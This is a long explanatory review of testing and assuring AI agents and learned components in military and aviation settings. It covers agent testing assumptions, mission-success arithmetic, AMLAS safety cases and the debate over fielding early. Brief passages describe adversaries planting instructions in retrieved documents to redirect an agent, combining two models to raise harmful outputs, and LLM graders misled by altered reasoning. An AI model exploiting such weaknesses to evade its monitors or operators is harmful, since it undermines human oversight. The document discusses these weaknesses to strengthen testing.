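Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice if the document explained what testers examine, at which stage and by what criterion. For each practice, they recorded the assumptions about the system under test that the description stated or directly implied. They compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and delegation. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in testing, procurement and policy to help interpret the findings.

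They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | What weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent invents new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
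| Specifiability | They know every tool and system it will connect to | Tools and other agents can join after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
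| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents send each other messages that they write as they go |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can step in | The agents work too fast, and change too much, for one person to follow |

Sorting behaviour into classes saves work because testers need only a few examples from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving military units. It might propose transferring a maintenance unit between support areas, or removing the main force's screening unit an hour before the force goes into action. Both are reassignments, so testers who sort by type of action might try only the harmless one. They could sort by consequence instead, but they would then have to foresee the consequences.

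An agent's use of tools also makes experiments harder to interpret. An agent tested in calm weather and again in a storm may consult different sources each time, so testers cannot easily tell whether the weather or the sources changed its performance. Language models can also mistake text in a retrieved document for an instruction, so an enemy could redirect the agent by planting such text, and a check of the document's format would not catch it.

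Combining agents can create dangers that none of them shows alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with an attacker's harmful requests less than 3% of the time. The attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using the two together. Although the experiment did not involve a military system, it is a good reason to retest the whole group whenever an agent joins.

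### A campaign plan from three agents

Another of their imagined systems helps plan military campaigns. Commanders give it an objective, and it develops options over a long planning cycle, remembering its earlier work and adjusting its priorities as the situation changes. It delegates supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents and combines their answers.

Suppose the objective is to land a brigade on an island. The supply agent plans for a landing on day 4, when enough ships will be available. The strike agent plans to destroy the coastal radars on day 1 so that the troops can land on day 2, before the enemy repairs them. The collection agent plans to send drones over the beach on day 3. Each plan is sound on its own assumptions, so each agent passes its own tests. But if the coordinating agent adopts the strike agent's date, the brigade will land two days before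 its supplies and one day before the drones fly over the beach.

Staff officers drawing up these plans would have had to talk to each other, and one would probably have asked about the date. Richard and colleagues point out that the coordinating agent replaces those conversations and the checking that came with them. Testers have to run the whole system and compare the three partial plans to find the fault. Reading the final plan may not be enough, because it may omit the dates its parts depend on.

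If the testers run the system again, it may choose a different beach, because a different early choice changes the later ones. Two staffs with the same question could therefore get different plans even if neither made a mistake. The testers need to know how much the plans vary, as well as how good any one of them is.

By the third week, the system's memory may contain a guess from the first week, for example that a harbour is too shallow for supply ships. If the system stores guesses and observations the same way, an officer who takes over the planning cannot tell that this one is a guess. It can affect every later plan, but current practice does not require a new test because the software version has not changed. Erasing the memory would restore the system that the testers approved, but also remove much of what makes it useful.

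Suppose the system then puts strikes ahead of supplies. The change may be a sensible response to new intelligence or a misreading of the commander's intent, and the plan could look the same either way. Testers need a record of what the system read and did before the change to tell which it was.

An officer still has to approve the plan, but a high approval rate could mean that the plans are good or that officers have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues want testers to record how often officers reject a recommendation, and why. Testers could also insert a plan with mismatched landing dates and count how many officers notice.

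### A hundred steps in a row

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right may sound reliable. But if a mission takes 100 steps, every step has to be right and errors are independent, its chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 99% chance of success, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

Correlation between errors can raise or lower the 37% completion rate. Suppose the reports are confusing in one mission out of ten, and the agent makes errors on 10% of steps in those missions and none in the others. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes 90% of missions. Clustered errors also helped the mine detector, by leaving more lanes completely clear.

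The chance of success can also be much lower than 37%. Testers often measure a single step by giving the agent a correct starting point, but during a mission the agent starts each step from its own earlier output. If small inaccuracies build up and raise the error rate steadily from 1% on the first step to 3% on the last, the chance of success drops to about 13%.

An agent completes more missions if it can recover from errors. If it notices and repairs half its errors before they do harm, it completes about 61% of missions, and if it repairs 90% of them, it completes about 90%. But if the check that repairs 90% of errors also spoils one correct step in 200, the success rate falls to 55%. Testers therefore have to measure both how often the agent repairs errors and how often it spoils correct steps.

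Dependence between steps also reduces how much testers learn from repeated trials. Fifty missions of 100 steps produce 5,000 results, but an early misunderstanding can affect everything that follows it. If the correlation between any two steps in the same mission is 0.1, the results are worth only about

5,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 460

independent steps. An analyst who treated all 5,000 as independent would make the margin of error for the agent's error rate less than a third of its proper size.

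Testers can avoid this problem by treating each whole mission as one trial and restoring the same memory before each run. The 3/p rule applies again, and 300 missions without a failure support a claim of 99% success in missions of that kind. But the claim covers only an agent with that starting memory. If the testers let the memory build up from mission to mission, a misunderstanding in the first could affect the other 299. To test agents with more accumulated memory, they could instead save copies of the memory after a day, a week and a month of realistic use, and run a separate series of missions from each copy.

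Variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether a change has improved an agent. Suppose two versions each complete about 80% of missions. With 50 runs of each, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

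### Four narrower claims

Richard and colleagues find no public evidence that would support a broad claim about how such a system will behave as a whole. They think testers could support several narrower claims if the necessary methods mature.

One claim is that the agent can be trusted for a bounded mission. For the planning system, this could mean proposing supply options for one brigade, using six named databases, with no power to issue orders. Developers of automated vehicles set similar limits through the operational design domain, but a military version is harder to write because the enemy will try to create conditions outside it. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also wants the military to accredit models for specific uses rather than for government work in general.

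Testers could also claim that an agent acts correctly throughout a mission. To check this, they would have to grade its steps as well as its final output, since an agent might produce a good plan after sending a draft to the wrong ally. Reading every step takes a long time, so researchers often use another language model as a grader. These graders' verdicts can change when the grading instructions are reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but none of its actions raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider such graders better suited to exploring results and choosing what people should review than to certifying a system.

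Executable constraints are rules that ordinary software checks before an agent's action takes effect. The software could reject any plan whose parts assume different landing dates, or block any message to an ally until an officer approves it. These checks resemble the run-time monitor on a taxiing aircraft, and engineers can sometimes prove that the rules work. But each rule has to be precise, and nobody has written one that reliably checks whether a plan follows the commander's intent.

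The remaining claim is about how much an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Testers measure this by repeating a task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and recording how much the agent's actions and results differ. Operators can then watch for behaviour outside that range. They could also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. A growing difference would suggest that accumulated memory is changing the agent's behaviour, though someone would still have to judge whether the change was for the worse. Comparing the agent only with its own recent behaviour is riskier, because a slow decline also shifts the baseline.

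### Limits of the review

Richard and colleagues reasoned from how agents work and what test methods require, without testing any agents, and much of the relevant literature predates the use of agents. They make a good case that agents can mislead testers, but they don't estimate how often this happens or how large the errors are. The 240 practices show what testers assume but not what goes wrong when an assumption fails, so they aren't 240 pieces of evidence for the conclusion. An agent with a short task, a fixed set of tools and no lasting memory might cause few of these problems.

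Public documents may give an incomplete picture of current practice. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and formal guidance leaves out much of what experienced test crews do. The researchers chose interviewees through personal relationships, so they may have missed people who would disagree.

The reviews identify supervisability as a problem but do not assess how testers could establish it. Establishing it would take experiments with human operators, which the reviews do not cover, and a stable record of the agent's behaviour to judge how far operators should rely on it. This omission matters for Agent Network because the Pentagon emphasises that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. A commander who chooses among the options the agents present has no say over those they left out.

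### Earlier advice to the Pentagon

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already urged the Pentagon to improve its testing of AI and autonomous systems. Its *Safe and Effective* (2025) is mostly about organisation. It recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, that operators work with developers from early on, and that testers share validated simulation tools. It also warns that technical measures may not directly reflect performance in operations, so testers and operators should keep revising those measures together.

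These changes would help someone testing Agent Network learn how the agents work and what commanders need from them. They would not settle how many missions to run, or whether last month's results still apply to an agent that has since gained a month of memories. Richard and colleagues focus on those questions, but pay less attention to how a test office would get the staff and access it needs.

At the launch of the CNAS report, Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that military AI may need updates within hours or days. Older military software was upgraded every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he suggested training people in combat units to test updates. That could work for announced changes, but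 to catch a change in an agent's memory, the unit would also have to test on a regular schedule or have an alarm for unusual behaviour.

DARPA moved its dogfighting agents from simulation to a real aircraft. According to Josh Wallin, who wrote the report, many of the new behaviours that had excited the developers in simulation made the test pilots switch the agents off and end the test. Wallin may have meant early flights, since the safety pilots did not have to take over during the later dogfights against an F-16. The pilots supervised the agent effectively in that they could stop it, but it could not complete its mission if they kept doing so.

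A second report by Wallin, published two months later (CNAS, 2025), argues that autonomous systems from different suppliers will need programming in advance to coordinate with each other. Testers could check the systems' behavior against fixed coordination rules. They would have much less to check against if agents wrote to each other in ordinary language, which is why Richard and colleagues also look at more structured ways for agents to hand over tasks.

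### Fielding early or waiting

Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo on military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has also listed testing among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a team with authority to waive requirements not set by law. Agent Network is one of seven projects meant to improve through rapid iteration and learn from failure, according to AFCEA, a defence technology association.

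There are good arguments for learning in use. Delaying a new system harms the soldiers it would have protected, and Richard and colleagues accept that testers can obtain some of the evidence about agents only in service. The war in Ukraine shows how quickly learning in use can work. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that American drones often did badly there at first, and that some companies succeeded after developing and testing their systems on the battlefield. Steckler also cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

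A drone's operator usually finds out within minutes whether it reached the target, but a commander who receives a poor option may never learn that a better one existed. Cameron Stanley, whose office leads Agent Network, told Congress in May 2026 that the Pentagon's existing AI and data tools had helped American forces strike about 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury (Stanley, 2026). That figure is evidence of speed and scale, but not of how many targets were correct. Steckler observes that faster strikes in Iran have not brought strategic success.

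Learning in use also depends on how often somebody checks the results. Suppose agents make a certain error in one option out of 1,000, and officers check one option in 20 against the original intelligence. On average, in every 20,000 options, they will find the error once and miss it 19 times. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence official outside the programme called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge. If the Pentagon cannot do that, it may learn little from fielding the agents early.

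People who favour more testing before use also worry about trust. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing rather than eliminate it, because carelessly fielded systems could endanger soldiers and make them unwilling to use AI at all. Shanahan warned that if the military rushes to keep up with China, it might discover only in battle that its systems don't work as intended. A bill published by Senator Coons's office (2026) would require officials to verify, before prototyping or formal development, that a military AI system's design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

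Such an early review could reveal a bad design but not how months of accumulated memory will affect an agent. Waiting will produce that evidence only if testers use the time to run long, realistic trials. Testers also lack agreed procedures, since the Pentagon's operational test manual leaves out generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the department has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

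The Pentagon could start by running the agents in shadow mode. For the island landing, the staff would finish their own plan before opening the agents' version. The mismatched dates would then take them an hour to check, instead of leaving a brigade without fuel. To learn whether officers would have caught the mistake under pressure, testers would need a later exercise in which the staff rely on the agents' plan.

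## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

Test scores, proofs, flight trials and shadow-mode logs each support part of a claim about a mission, and someone has to decide whether together they justify relying on the system. Engineers usually set out the reasoning in an assurance case. If the claim concerns only safety, they call it a safety case, and standards or regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control require one.

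The traditional safety case suits a system that engineers build to a precise specification and then leave unchanged. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern AI systems have no full specification of their behaviour, that developers discover many of their abilities only after training, and that a supplier may change the model after approval. Researchers at the University of York had already developed a method for learned components called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the example of a self-driving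 car that has to detect stop signs.

### The six stages of AMLAS

At each stage, engineers carry out prescribed activities, record the results and fill in an argument template. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

The work begins with scoping, in which engineers describe the component, the vehicle around it and the environment, and work out which safety requirements the component has to meet. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest starting from the number that a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then allowing for how many signs the car will pass and how many images it will get of each. In their example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place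 each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Other software has to filter out the false detections, because at 30 images per second a 1% rate would produce one about every three seconds.

Next, engineers turn these requirements into scores that developers can measure. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines misses, false alarms and how well the boxes fit the signs. The model has to keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Reporting the three results separately would be simpler, because in a combined score good results on two requirements can offset a poor result on the third. With the combined score, engineers also have to show that a model scoring 0.90 meets all three requirements.

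The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between types of sign. In the example, the developers have German images for a car that will drive in Britain, so they remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add artificial images of heavy rain because they have too few real ones. Completeness is the most demanding property, because the stated ranges of weather, light and damage allow 1,728 combinations. Although some are impossible, 300 images of each would total more than half a million. Balance has the drawback that the average score doesn't reflect how often a driver meets each type of sign.

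Developers then train many candidate models, log the reasons for their choices and compare the candidates on an internal test set. Paterson and colleagues suggest choosing one that offers the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. The chosen model's score is usually partly due to luck, which is one reason for the fifth stage, verification on data that the developers have not used. The verification set deliberately contains many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. These cases help testers find weaknesses, but the score on this set does not estimate the failure rate in service unless testers reweight the results.

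In *Implementing requirements using ML*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson divide deployment, the last stage, into integration, monitoring and updating. Designers have to make sure the surrounding system can tolerate an occasional wrong output. Operators can monitor the model's inputs, outputs and internal state, as well as the environment. Engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if a problem arises at any point.

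AMLAS gives engineers a thorough list of questions, but they still have to choose the pass marks. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) also criticizes AMLAS for concentrating on development, not fully dealing with systems that learn in service, and having few software tools for managing the evidence. The original method covers supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists AMLAS alongside several newer methods.

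### A case for the runway-sign detector

Suppose an airline wants to use the sign detector to warn crews at its four main airports. Its top claim could be that version 1 of the component misses at most two No Entry signs in 10,000 and gives at most one false warning in 500 taxi operations. The claim would apply to aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots in daylight and clear weather at those airports. The speed and the limit on misses come from Pai's example, and the rest is illustrative.

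| Part | Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A component within both limits makes the warning safe enough | Hazard analysis, fault tree, stopping distances | Crews taxi faster than 30 knots |
| Data | The recordings represent the airline's operations | Place, time, weather and camera for every recording; label checks | Most recordings show the same few signs |
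| Model | The aircraft carries the version that the testers ran | Development log; identical outputs on the aircraft's computer | A late change to the software altered the images |
| Testing | The component meets both limits | 15,000 independent approaches without a miss; at most eight false warnings in 7,500 taxi operations | Developers had already used the test signs for training |
| Monitoring | The airline will notice if performance gets worse | Comparison of detections with a map of signs after each flight | The map is out of date |

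The requirements need as much scrutiny as the network. NASA (2024) recommends checking that the component meets its specification, that the assumptions about its surroundings hold, and that the two together are enough to meet the safety requirement. Taxi speed is one such assumption. At 30 knots, the aircraft has 1.2 seconds to collect its twelve images. At 35 knots, it covers 54 metres while the pilot reacts and 27 metres while braking. If the component can detect signs only from 85 metres away, that leaves about 0.2 seconds, or two images, so even a perfect network could not produce six detections in time. If 1% of approaches take place at 35 knots, the warning comes too late for at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the limit. The airline can check how often aircraft taxi this fast by looking at its flight records.

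One published prototype used a reasonable amount of data for demonstrating the process, but nowhere near enough to support the airline's claim. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated 500 with a flight simulator and took about 50 real frames from online videos. They used 30% of the artificial images for testing. They also tested the network on the real frames, but then added those frames to the training data, so they could no longer use them as an independent test of the retrained network. Even if the network missed none of 50 independent real images, that would show only that it misses fewer than about 6% of such images.

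A reviewer should also catch a mistake in their requirements. The requirements set a minimum "precision" of above 95%, but define it as the share of real signs that the network detects, which is recall. A network could therefore meet this requirement and still raise any number of false alarms.

The monitoring subclaim is hard to check from the detector's output alone, because that output doesn't show which signs the detector missed. The airline can use satellite positions and an airport map to list the signs each aircraft passed. At the permitted rate, ten aircraft that pass 100 signs a day would miss only one every 50 days, so counting missed signs would be a slow way to detect a problem. Counting missed images would be faster, because the aircraft collect 1,200 images of signs a day. If the network normally misses 5% of images, a rise to 10% would mean about 120 misses a day instead of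 60, and the airline would probably notice within days. Pai warns that the miss rate may change as conditions drift, so the case should also say how long its claim is valid.

For each doubt, the team writing the case can find evidence that answers it, narrow the claim to avoid it, or record it as a remaining risk. If some crews do taxi at 35 knots, for example, the airline can enforce the speed limit or have the system show the crew that it is inactive above 30 knots.

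### How each sector sets the bar

Civil aviation requires hardware to meet a failure rate and software to follow a rigorous development process. The levels of rigour run from D, for failures with minor effects, to A, for catastrophic ones. Pai expects regulators to require both a failure rate and a level of rigour for learned components.

The required assurance level depends on what the system does with the network's output. Dmitriev and colleagues assign level D to a sign detector that only reads signs aloud to the pilot. The same network needs level C if it can apply the brakes, and level B or A if it guides an aircraft without a pilot.

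The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. According to *AI Safety* (2025), a helicopter conference paper, EASA asks applicants to specify a link between the model's performance metrics and the safety assessment. Pai's derivation is one way to supply that link. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation. In *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, Warwick reports that Boeing has demonstrated experimental taxiing and runway-safety systems in a joint project to help EASA set its requirements.

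The industry groups SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 have been working on a joint standard since 2019. They had not published it when Pai wrote in July 2025, and *GURU* still described it as under development in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that American and European regulators are developing guidance, but gives no timetable.

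Some researchers are already trying to reach the higher levels. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) aims for level C by adding checks specific to machine learning and designing the system to limit the effect of the network's errors. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) attempts level A with an approach called Overarching Properties. Under this approach, an applicant must argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system produces it, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last argument is especially hard for a neural network because nobody can list everything it has learned.

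*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report, describes the evidence an applicant needs about requirements, data, the trained model and its implementation. It leaves the question of how much evidence is enough to a later revision. Sufficient evidence was still the key question eight months later in a NASA talk, *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation* (Neogi, 2025).

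For road vehicles, UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous vehicles to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles more generally and also calls for an argument backed by evidence. Neither standard sets a single failure rate for all vehicles, so developers have to choose and justify their own targets.

The US military proposal, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), is closest to mission assurance. It counts damage to mission outcomes as a harm, alongside injury and property damage. The top claim in its assurance case is that the system will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk, within a stated scope and throughout its use. A programme prepares an assurance plan, establishes assurance by building the case, and then maintains it by monitoring and retesting.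 Developers choose their own method of assessing risk.

| Guidance | Failure rate | Process or argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional aviation | Required for hardware | Required for software, with rigour set by severity |
| EASA's machine learning guidance | Metrics must link to the safety assessment | Required |
| NASA's recommendations | Amount of evidence left open | Lists evidence for each step of development |
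| UL 4600 | Developer sets and justifies targets | Safety case and independent assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer sets and justifies targets | Safety argument and development process |
| Proposed US military framework | Set for each programme | Claims, assurance plan and acceptance |

Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders are confident enough in the claim and have accepted the case. Acceptance makes someone responsible, but people can be confident for bad reasons. A programme could meet this definition with an optimistic commander and a weak test, so the user should also insist on a numerical limit. Before accepting a good number, the user should ask how the testers chose their data.

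### The dispute over confidence

Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, is a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion and overlook evidence that doesn't. She would prefer that they try to show the system is unsafe.

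A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A careful search for hazards could have revealed the danger.

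Defenders of assurance cases reply that authors can include the search for problems in the case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* builds on Assurance 2.0, an approach that does this. Authors record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, such as the doubts in the airline's table. They must resolve each defeater or accept the remaining risk. An author can still list only defeaters that are easy to answer, so someone independent should look for others.

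Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds 12 serious problems, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the problems the first one found, so perhaps found half of all the problems, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the obvious problems.

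The other argument is about quantifying confidence in the whole case. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If at most one can be false, the chance is 75%, and if they can only be false together, it is 95%. If the assessor splits the data subclaim into AMLAS's four properties and is 95% confident in each, there are eight subclaims, and the figure under independence drops to 66%, although the evidence is the same. An author could therefore raise the apparent confidence by writing a less detailed case.

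Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed methods for such calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They showed that the methods can give implausible results. They also noted that the methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

A conservative calculation avoids some of these problems by assuming the worst about whatever the assessor doesn't know. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the detector misses no more than two signs in 10,000, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. In the worst case it then misses every sign, so the chance that it misses the next one could be as high as

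0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

To bring this down to two in 10,000, the assessor would need to be 99.99% confident that the detector misses no more than one in 10,000 signs. Few arguments could justify that much confidence. If separate evidence showed that even a bad version would miss no more than 1% of signs, the worst case would fall to about seven in 10,000. That is still over the limit, but it shows that a modest claim can help when it is very hard to doubt.

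Numbers are easier to defend when they describe one measurable property. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* proposes a dynamic assurance case, which combines a written argument with quantified confidence. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* calculates confidence in stated properties while an aircraft is operating. Engineers can check whether such figures are well calibrated, but they still have to assure the calculation itself, which the second paper leaves to future work.

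Evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions is thin. The published support for AMLAS consists largely of worked examples and accounts of its use, which show that engineers can follow the method. To test whether explicit defeaters help reviewers find flaws, researchers could plant a serious flaw in a case and give one group of reviewers a version with defeaters and another group the same evidence without them. If 70% of the first group found the flaw and 40% of the second did, about 40 reviewers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Until someone runs such trials, users have little reason to treat the existence of a case as evidence of safety, though it is still worth having as a record that others can challenge.

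### From the case to a decision

The user can accept the system, restrict its use, add a safeguard, gather more evidence or refuse it. The user may need to make different decisions for different parts of the same mission. Suppose the airline's testers record 15,000 daylight approaches without a miss, and 600 night approaches with two misses. If the airline has resolved the other doubts, including those about false warnings, it can accept the detector for daylight use.

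At night, the detector misses about one sign in 300, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. The airline should therefore restrict the warnings to daylight. The developers should improve the network before doing more night tests. More testing now would probably be a waste, because a detector that just met the limit would have less than a 1% chance of missing two or more signs in 600. More evidence is worth collecting when it could still change the decision, as it could have if the detector had missed no signs in 600 night approaches.

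A restriction works only if someone enforces it. Crews who get warnings during the day may expect them at night too, so the cockpit has to show clearly when the system is off.

A safeguard that helps with one fault can create a new hazard. If a red advertisement near one taxiway causes false warnings, the airline could suppress warnings where the airport map shows no sign. But the system would then give no warning about a temporary No Entry sign that is not yet on the map. The airline would have to add this hazard to the case and decide whether it is worse than the false warnings.

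Before refusing a system, the user should compare it with what would happen without it. Lee and colleagues describe such comparisons as common for AI systems, often against people or older systems that nobody formally certified. Suppose pilots overlook one No Entry sign in 1,000, and the detector catches half of those because the others are too faded for either to see. The warnings reduce the rate of missed signs to one in 2,000. But if pilots come to rely on the warnings and overlook twice as many signs, the benefit disappears. The airline therefore needs to know how the detector performs on the signs that pilots miss, and how the warnings affect pilots' attention.

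Costs can help to compare systems. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (Werner, Schumeg and colleagues) describes a "safety score" for US Army weapons that weights each correct or incorrect output by an expert's estimate of its cost. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. A detector with ten misses and no false alarms then has the same total cost as one with one miss and 900 false alarms. But the first may exceed the user's limit on misses, and the second may exceed the limit on false alarms, so the user should apply the limits first and use costs only to choose among the systems that meet both.

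### Evidence-based licensure

A decision to deploy need not cover the whole mission at once. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, describes evidence-based licensure, in which an authority licenses a system for conditions that testers have examined. The authority can widen the licence as evidence accumulates. It may also license a system only with particular operators, much as a driving licence for a car does not allow its holder to drive a heavy lorry. For the sign detector, the stages could be as follows:

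1. The detector runs in shadow mode for about five months, until ten aircraft have passed 15,000 signs.
2. Trained crews receive warnings in daylight at the four airports.
3. An improved version gives warnings at night, once it has passed its own tests.
4. The system may brake automatically, after a new hazard analysis and tests against a stricter limit.

The step from day to night could take much longer than the first step. If the fleet passes only ten of its 100 daily signs at night, it will need about four years to pass 15,000 at night. The airline can shorten this time by arranging night trials or pooling data with other airlines. It must also check that the improved version still works in daylight.

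Tate wants to remove the boundaries between development, operational testing and checks after deployment, so that all three add to one body of evidence. This would save a lot of repeated work, but to keep the verification independent, the authority would still have to set some recordings aside before the developers see them.

Tate also wants testers to examine a system's internal decisions. If a vehicle hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, planned a bad path or chose the collision to avoid something worse. A system that consistently acts for the right reasons might deserve some trust in situations that nobody has tested. Tracing decisions this way is feasible when separate modules handle detection and planning and engineers can log what passes between them. It is much harder when one network turns camera images directly into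 steering commands.

The authority must be able to narrow a licence as well as widen it. For the sign detector, triggers could include a missed sign, a rising miss rate per image, a new camera or a change in how crews respond. Kapusta and colleagues similarly make a declaration of assurance depend on continued oversight. An agent whose memory changes its behaviour would need triggers that do not depend on a new software version.

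### Who owns the remaining risk

Some risk remains whatever the decision, and a named person should accept it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, the greater the risk, the higher the authority that must accept it, and a representative of the users has to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. According to Werner and colleagues, Army rules also require evidence that a system is safe, suitable and supportable before it is released to the field. The engineers who built the system can explain the risk, but they should not accept it on behalf of the soldiers who will depend on the system.

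The person who accepts the risk needs to see the unresolved doubts stated in terms of the mission. The commander of a mine-clearance team can accept or refuse the risk when told that "about two lanes in three will still contain a mine", but "recall is 95%" is little help. Passengers and bystanders usually have no such choice, so a regulator has to set limits on their behalf.

Acceptance should apply to a particular version, a stated set of conditions and a fixed period. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that another company owns and may update without notice. A user who accepted the risk of one version could be running another a week later. The contract should require notice of any change and let the user keep the old version until the new one has passed its tests.
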